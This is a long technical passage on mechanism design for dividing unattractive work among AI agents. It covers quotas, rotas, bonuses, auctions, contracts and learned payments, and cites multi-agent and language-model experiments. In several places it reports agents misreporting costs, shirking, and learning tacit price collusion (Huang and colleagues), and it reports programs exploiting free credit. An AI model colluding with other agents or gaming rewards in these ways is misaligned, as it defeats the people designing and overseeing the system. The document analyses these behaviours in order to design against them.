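A rigid rota assigns jobs without regard to which agent would find them easiest that day. Asking the agents does not help by itself, since each can avoid work by saying that every job is hard. Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; final version 2007) solves this problem without payments by linking many similar decisions and requiring each agent to report each preference as often as it would be expected to have it. An agent expected to find half the jobs hard must report exactly half of them as hard.

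Suppose a job takes each of two agents either 1 or 4 units of effort, with equal probability and independently. The team gives the job to the agent that reports the lower number and tosses a coin if the reports match. With a single job and no quota, both agents report 4, and the expected effort is 2.5, the same as under a fixed rotation. If both reported truthfully, it would be 1.75, because the job would take 4 units only when both agents needed 4.

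Suppose there are two jobs and each agent must call exactly one of them costly. An agent that finds one costly and the other easy does best by telling the truth. If both jobs are costly or both are easy, it has to misreport one. The expected cost is 2.125 per job, so linking just two jobs achieves half of the possible saving.

The forced misreports become rarer as the number of jobs grows. In this example, agents misreport 25% of jobs when there are two, 12% when there are ten and 4% when there are a hundred. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced misreports shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions.

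They also prove a general result for any decision rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would give one agent a higher expected payoff without lowering another's. There is always an equilibrium in which agents lie as little as the ration allows, and as K grows, every equilibrium approaches the payoffs that the rule would give if everyone were honest. An agent that is as truthful as possible gets close to its target payoff whatever the others do. With more than two agents, preventing collusion also requires checking for suspicious patterns across their reports and replacing those reports with random ones. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the paper, but the theorem still holds.

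The proof assumes that preferences are independent across agents and decisions, which may not be true of teams of software agents. Copies of one language model are likely to find the same jobs hard, in which case finding out who minds least is of little use. If the jobs arrive over time, agents must also be patient enough to save their claims for later. An agent may withdraw from the whole arrangement, but it can't be allowed to refuse single jobs, because it could then lie about some of them and refuse the ones it didn't want.

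The designer also has to know how often jobs are really burdensome. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) examines what happens when the number of decisions is limited or the quota is wrong. In one example, a doctor who wants to overprescribe painkillers has to keep to a quota. With 100 patients and a suitable quota, the expected number who get the wrong medication is at most five. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates their need by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong medication.

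Errors can be larger when there are more than two possible reports, because one mismatch may cause what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". An agent with one more high-cost job than its quota allows might report it as medium, and then have to report a medium-cost job as low. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no mechanism of this kind can achieve the same result for every distribution of costs, even within a narrow range of distributions, unless the result ignores agents' reports. Quotas still offer the best guarantee available when the designer's estimate of the distribution is wrong.

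### Designing a quota

Many disputes over a quota come from a poor choice of unit. In Cleanup, a unit could be one use of the cleaning beam, one cell of waste removed or one step spent on duty. Counting uses of the beam would be a mistake, because a team could easily meet the quota and still score badly. In Gallego's experiment, before any revision of its instructions, the small model Gemma 4 26B wrote a program in which all ten agents fired the beam continually and ate nothing, so each finished on −1,000.

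Counting waste removed is better, but an agent whose turn comes when the river is clean cannot remove any. Counting time on duty works in that case, as long as the agent has to respond when waste appears. The developer should also decide beforehand who gets credit when two agents finish a job together, or when one agent undoes another's completed work.

The total quota should be enough to do the job and no more. The Cleanup teams that Radke and colleagues trained earned more with two cleaners out of six than with four. In a comparison where Gallego revised only the instructions, every agent in one of Sonnet's teams cleaned and none ate. The team had a perfect equality score of 1.00, but each agent lost about 287 points. If the amount of work varies, the team also needs some agents in reserve. In Sonnet's rotating program, two agents usually cleaned, but all ten did so once waste reached 40%.

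Dividing the work equally is fair only if a turn is about equally burdensome for every agent and all of them can do it. In the three-step rota, an agent that could do neither of the bad steps would make two out of three projects fail. If the others did all the bad steps instead, each would earn 3 points over three projects while the weaker agent earned 15. It would be better to give that agent a different unattractive job, if there is one, or let agents trade their turns.

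Rotation can also waste skill and time. Wu, Ghadami and colleagues (2022), in *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams*, trained agents to put out fires and rescue people at two sites in a simulated disaster. The training penalised agents for taking tasks far below their abilities and for moving between sites. A rota that ignored skill and location would regularly cause both problems.

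Checking matters because an agent can take its turn and still do the job carelessly. In the earlier example, a bad step takes 4 units of time, worth 2 points. Suppose an agent can do it carelessly in 1 unit, worth 0.5. If an agent that is caught only has to redo the step properly, it loses an average of 0.5 + 2p points by working carelessly, where p is the probability of a check. The agent therefore does better by working carelessly unless the developer checks at least 75% of the time. If the agent also loses its next good step, worth 3 points, checking 30% of the time is enough, provided that the agent does not discount that loss.

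When an agent misses a turn, someone else usually has to do the job at once or the project will fail. The agent can then owe a turn, but owing one turn for each one missed may not deter it. At the effective discount of 0.72 in the earlier example, the agent saves 1 point now by skipping a bad step and loses only 0.72 by doing an extra one in the next project. With two extra steps it would lose 1.44, which is enough to deter it if it really has to do them. Where agents claim their steps through software, the developer can enforce this by refusing an agent's claims to good steps until it has caught up.

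The developer should also find out why the agent missed its turn. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, for example, agents stopped replying, and no penalty would have brought them back. A rota for such a team needs a substitute for every turn.

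## Setting a price for unattractive work

Under a rota, an agent does an unattractive task now in return for a better one later. A side payment compensates the agent at once, so the arrangement does not depend on the agent staying in the team or giving much weight to future rewards. The developer has to decide how large the payment is, who funds it and what an agent must do to earn it.

### The size of the payment

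In the earlier example project, one step earns 5 points, the other two earn 1 each, and every step takes 4 units of time. With a bonus of 4 points on each 1-point step, all three earn 5, or 1.25 per unit of time, so no agent gains by holding out for the step that originally earned more. If the bonuses come from outside the team, they add up to 8 points per project, more than the 7 points the steps earn without them.

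Steps of different lengths need different bonuses. If the best step pays p points per unit of time, a step with reward r and time t needs a bonus of

p × t − r

to match it. When the steps pay 5 points for 4 units, 4 for 2 and 1 for 4, the best rate is 2 and the bonuses are 3, 0 and 7. Raising the last step to 5 points would make it look as good as the others, but it would still pay only 1.25 per unit.

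Sometimes a much smaller bonus is enough. If agents can earn 0.5 points per unit elsewhere, as in the rota example, any bonus above 1 makes a bad step better than outside work. The bonus needs to be 4 only because an agent may hope to get the good step instead. If agents choose in a fixed order and cannot change their claims, they can no longer hope for the good step once it is taken, so two bonuses of just over 1 can replace the two bonuses of 4.

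A payment below the cost of the job can also help when agents are waiting for each other to do it. In the volunteer's dilemma, paying w to every volunteer lowers the cost of volunteering from c to c − w, and the probability that nobody volunteers becomes ((c − w)/b)^(n/(n−1)). With five agents (n = 5), a benefit of b = 1 and a cost of c = 0.25, a payment of 0.125 cuts that probability from 18% to 7%. But about two agents volunteer on average, so the developer pays about 0.25 in total. The developer could instead pay that amount to one named agent, which would cover its whole cost, and the job would always get done.

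In *Mechanism Design for Efficient Task Allocation*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) look for the smallest subsidies that ensure every job is done in every equilibrium. In their model, agents that choose the same job share its work, and each tries to do as little as possible. With two agents and jobs of 1 and 10 units, changing how agents split the work cannot ensure that both jobs are done, because an agent on the small job never does more than 1 unit.

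In another example, four agents choose between two jobs of 1 unit each. Without subsidies they all choose the same job and do 0.25 each, since an agent that switched would do a whole unit alone. Paying a lone switcher slightly more than 0.75 prevents this. Gong and colleagues found a cheaper method, which keeps that offer and also promises each agent slightly more than 1/6 if two are on each job. Each agent's work minus its payment is then just under 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. An agent that switched would be the third on the other job and do exactly 1/3, so none switches. The developer pays about 0.67 in total, and the offer of 0.75 is needed only to get the first agent to move. With ten agents and jobs of 5 and 2 units, the same method costs about 0.89, compared with at least 1.5 for paying one agent to stay alone on either job.

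These savings assume that the agents have reached equilibrium. Until then, learning agents would sometimes collect the larger payment as they experiment, so the budget has to cover it.

### Funding the payment within the team

The three steps yield 7 points in total, or 7/3 per agent. To equalise earnings without adding outside points, the agent with the good step gives up 5 − 7/3 = 8/3 points, and each of the other two receives half of that, 4/3. A developer could also remove the gap by charging 4 points for the good step and keeping them.

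| | Good step pays | Each bad step pays | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside bonus | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Transfer within the team | 7/3 | 7/3 | 0 |
| Charge for the good step | 1 | 1 | −4 |

All three remedies make the steps equally attractive, but they differ in whether agents gain by taking part. If each agent could earn 2 points elsewhere in the same time, all of them would leave under the charge, while the transfer would put each one 1/3 of a point ahead. The rota gives the same average gain, but agents have to wait for it. If agents could earn 2.4 points elsewhere, they would leave under the transfer too, and the team would need at least 0.2 points from outside to keep all three agents.

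The transfer depends on which step each agent did, so Holmstrom's theorem does not rule it out. The software should collect the full 8/3 when an agent claims the good step. If that agent instead paid 4/3 for each bad step that a teammate completed, it would keep all 5 points when its teammates did nothing, so it would prefer them to stay idle unless it valued the project's success.

When steps differ in length, the transfer should equalise points per unit of time. For example, if three steps earn 5 points for 4 units of time, 4 points for 2 units and 1 point for 4 units, the average is 1 point per unit. Their holders should therefore end with 4, 2 and 4 points, so the first gives up 1 point, the second gives up 2 and the third receives 3.

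### An auction when costs are private

When only the agents know what a job costs them, each can exaggerate its cost to ask for more. A second-price procurement auction removes this incentive. Each agent bids a price for doing the job, and the lowest bidder does it and is paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose the job costs three agents 2, 5 and 8. If they bid truthfully, the cost-2 agent does the job, receives 5 and gains 3.

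An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives. The agent whose cost is 2 receives 5 with any bid below 5, and would lose the job by bidding higher. The agent whose cost is 5 could win by bidding below 2, but it would then receive 2 for work that costs it 5. Bidding truthfully is therefore best whatever the others bid.

In a first-price auction, the winner receives its own bid. The cost-2 agent would like to bid just under 5, but it has to guess the other bids. If it bids 6 and the cost-5 agent bids 5.5, the cost-5 agent gets the job and the team spends 3 more units of effort than necessary. Csóka notes in *Efficient Teamwork* that first-price auctions are still among the most common in practice, although they do not guarantee that the lowest-cost agent wins and their equilibrium is usually hard to calculate.

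The second-price auction stops being truthful if the losing bidders fund the payment. If they split the payment of 5, each pays 2.5. The cost-5 agent can lower the payment to 3, and its own share to 1.5, by bidding 3. A bid just above 2 would lower its share to about 1. The cost-8 agent could do the same. Neither knows exactly how low it can bid, and if either bids below 2, it wins a job it does not want.

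*Fair imposition* (Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a team that must do one unwanted job and fund the payment for it. It begins with a rule that shares the cost equally. With three agents, the lowest bidder does the job and receives one third of its bid from each of the others. Suppose the job costs the first agent 2 and the others at least 5. If all bid truthfully, the first agent receives 4/3 and everyone loses 2/3. If the first agent instead bids just under 5, it still gets the job but receives almost 10/3.

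No rule can guarantee all three of these properties for every possible set of costs: truthful bidding is always best, the cheapest agent does the job, and payments within the team sum to zero.

A case with two agents shows why. Let their costs be x and y. To keep bids truthful, the rule must pay the winner the other agent's cost, plus an amount that the winner's own bid cannot affect. The loser receives only such an amount. Call these amounts h₁(y) for the agent with cost x and h₂(x) for the agent with cost y. If x is lower, balance requires

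y + h₁(y) + h₂(x) = 0,

which can hold for every lower x only if h₂(x) stays constant as x changes. If x is higher, balance requires

x + h₁(y) + h₂(x) = 0,

so h₂(x) has to fall by 1 whenever x rises by 1. It cannot do both.

Porter and colleagues therefore keep truthfulness and efficiency and give up exact balance. In both their rules, the lowest bidder receives the second-lowest bid, and every agent, including the winner, pays a charge that depends only on the other agents' bids. One rule sets the charge at a third of the second-lowest of those bids and never needs outside money. The other sets it at a third of the lowest. The table gives each agent's gain or loss after the cost of the work.

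| | Cost-2 agent | Cost-5 agent | Cost-8 agent | Outside money | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider pays the second price | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Losers split the second price (truthful bids) | 3 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | No |
| Charge based on second-lowest other bid | 1/3 | −8/3 | −5/3 | −2 | Yes |
| Charge based on lowest other bid | 4/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 2 | Yes |

Under the rule that needs no outside money, the team collects 7, pays out 5, and cannot keep the remaining 2. The rule also treats the cost-5 agent worse than the cost-8 agent, although the cost-5 agent would have been the better substitute. Porter and colleagues call this a "competence penalty" and prove that no truthful rule without outside money can both avoid it and keep every agent's loss within a reasonable limit.

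The rule that does need outside money never needs more than the difference between the two lowest costs. Copies of one language model may have similar costs, so a small reserve would then be enough. But both rules charge agents for a job they did not do, and Porter and colleagues assume that a central authority can compel the agents to pay. Separate owners would agree to pay only if having the job done were worth at least as much to them as the charge.

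A team can instead keep truthfulness and exact balance by giving up efficiency. The software could pick one agent at random to fund the job and let the other two bid. If it picks the cost-2 agent, the cost-5 agent does the work and receives 8. If it picks either of the others, the cost-2 agent does the work. The job then takes 3 units of effort on average instead of 2.

Teams that share work without money face a similar choice. The 2026 paper *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* shows that no mechanism can allocate tasks efficiently, keep workloads balanced and guarantee truthful reports all at once. When workloads must stay balanced, the mechanism cannot compensate a worker by assigning them fewer tasks.

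Agents that bid against each other repeatedly may also learn to keep prices high. If the cost-5 agent bids 8, the winner receives 8 instead of 5 and can bid high in a later auction to benefit the cost-5 agent in return. In a simulated market, Huang and colleagues found that seller agents could gradually start keeping prices high even when they had no channel for making an agreement.

### A price that rises until someone accepts

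A developer can also find a price by raising it until an agent takes the job. If the price starts at 1 and rises by 1 each round, the cost-2 agent could accept in round 3 and gain 1. But if it has learned that no other agent will accept below 5, it can wait until round 5 and gain 3. The developer then pays as much as in the second-price auction and gets the job done two rounds later than if the agent had accepted in round 3.

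Waiting is risky if another agent might accept first. Suppose this happens with probability h in each round, and the price rises by d. An agent with a current profit of π, which does not discount the future, does better to wait another round if

(1 − h)(π + d) > π, or π < d(1 − h)/h.

With d = 1 and a 20% chance of losing the job, the agent waits until its profit reaches 4. With a 50% chance, it accepts at a profit of 1. If no other agent can do the job, it waits until the last round.

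Trained agents could learn from rewards to wait for a higher price, since they earn more in runs where they accept later. Prompted agents could learn to do so from a record of past prices. In the three-step project, raising the price of a bad step from 1 in round 1 to 5 in round 5 might teach agents to leave the step until the final round, when one misjudgement would make the project fail. Huang and colleagues did not test any such price, so nobody knows how quickly their agents would learn to wait.

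A cap limits what an agent can gain by waiting. The price could instead stay fixed during each project, rising after a project in which nobody took the job and falling after one in which several agents tried to. An agent that holds out would then give up the current project's payment. The agents could still raise the next price by all refusing the job, but each would have an incentive to accept it while the others refused.

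### What an agent must do to earn the payment

If agents are paid for claiming a bad step, an agent could claim one, collect 5 points and spend no time on it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to a Task Delegation Problem* (Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta, 2020) examines a related problem, in which an operator hires one agent for several tasks and cares about their order. The agent prefers a different order, perhaps with the unpleasant tasks last. If its payment depends on the effort it reports, it can make no effort and still be paid.

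Their solution chooses an agent by auction and pays it according to the order in which it actually does the tasks. Suppose the winner's preferred order is 3 units away from the operator's, the next-best bidder's is 5 units away, and each unit of adjustment costs 1. The winner receives 5 minus the distance that remains when it has finished. If it follows the operator's order exactly, it receives 5 and spends 3. If it makes no effort, it receives 2 and spends nothing. It gains 2 either way, so the payment covers its effort but gives it no reason to make any. Paying slightly more per unit would give it a reason, but also a small incentive to misreport its preferences in the auction.

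Results are easier to observe than effort, but they depend partly on luck. In one of Csóka's examples, an agent can spend 3 for a 60% chance of success or 4 for a 70% chance, and nobody else can see which it chose. Spending 1 more raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, so the extra care is worthwhile only if success pays at least 10 more than failure. If success pays 10 and failure pays nothing, a careful agent receives 7 on average for work that costs it 4. Paying 7 for success and charging 3 for failure keeps the gap at 10 and lowers the average payment to 4, but this works only if the agent or its owner can afford the charge.

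The cheapest agent may be the wrong choice if it often fails. If success is worth 20, an agent that costs 2 and succeeds 60% of the time produces an average surplus of 10, while one that costs 5 and succeeds 90% of the time produces 13. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction for this situation, in which language model providers bid before the work and receive payment only after an evaluation.

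*MarketBench* (2026) includes a trial market in which six language models bid for tasks. A model that fails pays a penalty, and a different model makes the second attempt. These rules are a useful safeguard against an agent that takes a job and neglects it. However, the operator chose the winner with its own scoring rule and paid the models' running costs, so the trial did not cleanly test an auction among independent suppliers.

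A bonus that depends on the whole project's success makes an agent bear the risk that its teammates fail. Suppose a bad step pays 1 point for certain, and the agent could earn 2 elsewhere. With a bonus of 4 on success, the step is worth taking if the project has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. With a bonus of 4/3, which the team can fund itself, the chance must be above 75%. Paying for each completed step is safer if agents doubt each other.

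### Charging for idleness in a warehouse

A penalty for idleness also makes work more attractive relative to doing nothing. Huang and colleagues built a simulated warehouse in which a picker moved items from shelves to a buffer and a packer shipped them. Each agent earned 10 points per completed operation and lost 0.1 points per idle second. The packer worked faster than the picker, so the buffer often ran empty and the packer lost points while it waited. The agents could not communicate, and the software allowed either to do the other's job.

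With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over picking in 9 of 10 runs, four times from the start and five times at the second task. With GPT-4o mini, it never took over in 10 runs, and in one of them its score fell to −18.8 while it waited. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in 10,000 experiments, so the two models clearly behaved differently.

The effect of the penalty is much less certain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the packer might have kept to its role without the penalty, but they did not test this. Picking an item also earned the packer 10 points, as much as it would lose by idling for 100 seconds, so the reward alone could explain the takeover. Separating the two effects would require runs with the picking reward but no penalty, and runs with the penalty but no picking reward.

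It is also unclear whether the takeover helped. The picker had not avoided its job and was only slower than the packer. Since each stage had room for one agent at a time, a packer that picked may have got in the picker's way. Huang and colleagues treat the switch as a failure of role stability, but they recorded only whether it happened, not how many items the warehouse shipped. A penalty for idleness gives agents a reason to look busy, which may lead them to take over each other's work while a less rewarding job stays undone.

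### Whether language models respond to the size of a stake

All the calculations above assume that agents change their behaviour when the numbers change. Two studies from October 2026 give reasons to doubt that language models do this, although neither tested a bonus for an unattractive job.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents play a game with a shared risk. Each agent starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, there is a probability p that everyone loses whatever they have left. If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, it keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does better to contribute nothing when p is below 50%, and to contribute exactly 120 when p is above 50%.

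Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Their average contributions changed by at most 0.2 units between risks below 50% and risks above it. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and so nothing to gain by contributing. In earlier experiments with people, groups met the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

The researchers then used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions.

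| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, most models stopped contributing, or almost stopped, when there was no risk. Neutral wording alone had little effect on contributions at zero risk, so the stated goal seems to have caused the drop. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. Claude and Gemini responded to whether there was any risk, but not to how large it was.

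Poor arithmetic does not always explain why the models failed to respond to risk. In answers to separate questions during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff at each level of risk, yet they contributed nearly the same amounts at every level. Huynh and colleagues point out that a strongly risk-averse agent might reasonably pay its share even at 10% risk. Risk aversion cannot explain contributions at zero risk, or those that Qwen and Grok kept making after the outcome was settled. The researchers ran only ten games per condition and tried only one wording of the goal.

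Liu and colleagues, whose results for the volunteer's dilemma appeared earlier, found that small open models responded more to costs. In their public goods game, cutting a contributor's return on each unit from 0.8 to 0.4 tripled the private cost of contributing, from 0.2 to 0.6. Contributions fell from 60% to 57% among models fresh from initial training, and from 42% to 31% among models at the last stage of training. Later training therefore made the models less cooperative and more sensitive to cost.

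If a payment works like a reduction in cost, the volunteer's dilemma results imply that a payment worth a quarter of the benefit would raise volunteering among the last-stage models by only about 4 percentage points. This estimate is rough because a model may react differently to an announced bonus than to a lower cost, and because these models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

A developer should therefore measure how a model responds to bonuses before relying on a calculated price. In the three-step project, the developer could run the same team with bonuses of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on each bad step, stating the agents' goal in the prompt. If coverage is the same at 0 and 8, there is no point in adjusting the price. If coverage rises at 2 and then levels off, the bonus of 4 is larger than needed. The test should also record who does the good step, because with a bonus of 8 each bad step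 earns 9 and the good one becomes the step to avoid. The developer should then run the team again without the bonus, since bonuses can make an agent less willing to help once they are withdrawn.

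## Experiments in which learning agents pay each other

A developer who sets a price for unattractive work needs to know roughly how much reward each agent gives up by doing it. Agents could instead set the payments themselves. In Cleanup, for example, a harvester loses apples when nobody cleans, so it has a reason to pay a cleaner. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used small neural networks that learned only from rewards. These agents often learned to pay for useful work, but under conditions that a real team might not have.

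### Markets inside a learning system

Researchers first used payments between agents to assign credit inside a single learning system. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the idea to John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules bid for the chance to act. Jürgen Schmidhuber later required the system to conserve credit, so that no rule could create it from nothing, and Eric Baum added strict ownership in his Hayek machine.

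The Hayek machine auctions the right to act among a population of small programs. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, keeps any reward and collects the next winner's bid. Suppose one program moves a block out of the way, which earns nothing, and another then completes a stack worth 10. If the first buys the right to act for 2 and sells it to the second for 6, each program gains 4. A program can therefore profit from a step that earns no reward, because the next program pays for what that step made possible.

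Payments between programs give correct credit only if each payment comes out of another program's wealth, so that new money enters only when the system earns a reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, broke this rule in several ways, and each time the programs learned to exploit the source of free money instead of solving the problems. They also tried choosing the winner by a lottery weighted by bids, so that no program could keep the right to act by outbidding the others. That version never solved a problem with more than six blocks, whereas the standard version solved almost all random problems with stacks of 200. In Holland's systems, a rule could profit just by being active when a reward arrived, much as a lazy agent profits from a shared reward.

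In the Hayek machine, a program that refuses to bid for a dull step does little harm because a new program can enter and do it, but a team with fixed members can't bring in a replacement. The machine also lets only one program act at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into separate goods so that many agents can work at once, but they leave open how standard learning problems would fit this scheme.

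### Gifts without commitment

The simplest way to let trained agents pay each other is to make giving one of their actions. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with ten agents in Harvest, a game where apples grow back only near remaining apples. An agent could give away 1 point, split among the agents in front of it. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

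Lupu and Precup compared agents that gave away their own points with agents that had a separate gift budget of either 40 points per episode or 1 point for every two apples eaten. Without gifts, the agents went through a collapse between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training, in which they stripped the orchard. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse. Only the agents that gave away their own points avoided it, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

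Generosity was probably not the main reason. Agents choose many actions at random early in training, so they sometimes gave points away by accident. An agent could prevent this loss by using the beam to remove whoever stood in front of it. Lupu and Precup suggest that agents therefore learned to aim the beam before they needed it to limit the number of harvesters. Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint, because in tests without gifts or the beam, these agents became greedy more slowly than the others.

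But the agents eventually almost stopped giving. Once an agent has received a benefit, paying for it is worthwhile only if the payment improves another agent's later behaviour. The agents in this experiment could not tell each other apart, so they could not favour those that had been generous.

### Learning what to pay

A payment can change how a learning agent behaves later, but ordinary reinforcement learning is poor at detecting this. If an agent pays a teammate 2 points for cleaning, it loses the 2 points in that episode, while the teammate may need many more updates before it cleans regularly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore trained payments separately from other actions. Each agent has one network that chooses its actions and another that decides how much to pay every other agent, based on what they have just done. Training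 repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, receiving their own rewards plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its behaviour to increase this total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated behaviour.
4. Each payer estimates how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update, and how that would have changed the payer's own reward in the second episode. It then adjusts its payments to increase this reward, minus a charge for what it paid.

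The estimate in the last step multiplies two effects, how much the payment changes the recipient's behaviour and how much that behaviour changes the payer's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues analyse, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2. If the payer offers x for cooperating and y for defecting, the recipient's update changes its probability of cooperating in proportion to

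x − y − 1.

A higher x makes cooperation more likely, and cooperation is worth 2 to the payer, so the payer raises x and lowers y. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents end up cooperating, but their proof does not include the cost of the payments.

They then tested the method in the Escape Room, where one agent has to give up 1 point to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, because then two have to pull the lever. Across 20 runs, agents with learned payments came close to both totals. Agents that could not pay never found a cooperative solution, and their totals were negative. When paying was just another action, agents sometimes succeeded, but the results varied widely between runs.

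In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained two agents on small maps, with 50 steps per episode and five runs per method. One agent learned to specialise in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than agents without payments or agents with a built-in aversion to inequality. Their score approached that of a single controller trained to run both agents. The agents in the comparison groups also learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

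The payments cost the payer almost nothing, because the charge for paying had a weight of only 0.0001 in Cleanup. An agent that paid the maximum of 2 points at all 50 steps would give its teammate 100 points, but the charge to its payment network would be at most 0.01. In effect, the points came from outside the team and the agents decided how to distribute them. Yang and colleagues found that too large a charge drove payments to zero before the agents had time to learn what the payments did.

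The Cleanup experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can learn which work to reward, but weak evidence that they would pay for the rewards from their own earnings. The Escape Room experiment is stronger evidence that they would, because it applied the charge for giving rewards at full weight, although the payment network learned more slowly from the charge than from the benefits.

Payments can also benefit the payer while lowering the team's total reward. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the payer got its partner to cooperate but defected itself. Their joint reward was close to −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated.

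### When the rewards change

Learned payments work less well when the size of the rewards changes during training. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested the 2020 method again in the prisoner's dilemma, Harvest and a coin-collecting game, with 20 runs per experiment. With the original rewards, it again produced high cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When the rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated, cooperation fell substantially in every game except the four-player coin game.

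A limit on payments is one possible reason. In the 2020 version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could pay at most 3. If all the rewards become ten times as large, an agent that cooperates gives up 10 instead of 1, and the largest payment can no longer make up for that loss.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method in which payments depend on differences between the agents' rewards and so grow with those rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that amount. This difference is added to the first agent's reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. If a defector earns 0 while its partner earns −3, the difference is −3, so the defector ends with −3 and its partner with 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. DRIVE kept cooperation high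 through most of the changes, but it depends on truthful replies, because a neighbour that exaggerates the difference can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

DRIVE might also work poorly in Cleanup. If a harvester receives a reward of 1 for an apple while a cleaner receives nothing, the exchange leaves the harvester with 0 and the cleaner with 1. This encourages cleaning but removes the incentive to harvest. Altmann and colleagues tested games in which all the agents should behave alike, so their results do not show whether a team using DRIVE could divide its labour.

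### Contracts that bind

A contract sets the payment before anyone works, so the payer cannot withhold it afterwards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let one agent in Cleanup propose a payment for each piece of waste removed. The contract takes effect only if every other agent accepts, and the software then makes the transfers automatically for the rest of the episode. The contract changes only the reward for cleaning, so agents can still choose not to clean.

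In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the proposed contract requires an agent that defects to pay 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table gives one agent's reward.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

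Without the contract, defecting is always better, so both agents end with −2. The contract makes cooperating always better, and both end with −1, so each agent has a selfish reason to accept it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no agent relies on a threat that would lower its own reward if carried out, the agents maximise their total reward. Suppose two agents would earn 1 each without a contract and could earn at most 10 in total with one. The second agent will accept any contract that leaves it with slightly more than 1, so the proposer can keep almost 9. A contract that produced a smaller total would leave less for the proposer, so the proposer does best by offering the one with the largest total.

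The proof requires that every agent observes the full state of the game and that a contract can depend on any state and any agent's actions. Holmstrom's theorem therefore does not apply. The contract must also allow transfers large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by deviating. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount of 1% per step, the proof's limit on transfers is 100.

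The result holds only if a single agent can make proposals. If several can, an agent may behave inefficiently to improve its position before another makes a proposal. The single proposer takes the whole gain from the contract, and the others do no better than they would without one. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers to make the outcome fairer, though this may reduce the total gain.

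The contracts in the Cleanup experiment were much simpler than those in the theorem. The proposer chose a payment between 0 and 0.2 apples for each piece of waste cleaned up, and the other agents split the payment equally. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any of the available contracts was good enough.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could find good contracts with two agents but had difficulty with four and eight. One likely reason is that a good contract looks poor until the agents have learned how to respond to it, so the proposer may abandon it too early. The researchers' method, MOCA, first trains the agents to play under randomly chosen contracts. It then fixes their behaviour in the game and trains them to propose, accept and reject contracts. To make this second stage easier, only two randomly chosen agents' responses count towards each decision, so in a team of eight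 most agents have no veto.

With two, four and eight agents in Cleanup, MOCA produced higher total rewards over five runs than selfish training or gifts, and at least matched a single controller trained to run all the agents. Matching that controller doesn't prove the teams were close to the best possible result, because the number of joint actions it has to choose among grows very quickly with team size.

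The researchers also made the problem easier by giving each agent a short summary of the game, including the positions of the nearest apple and the nearest waste. They had decided in advance that the contract would pay for removing waste, so the agents only had to learn how much to pay. Identifying which work is worth paying for could be harder in a less familiar task.

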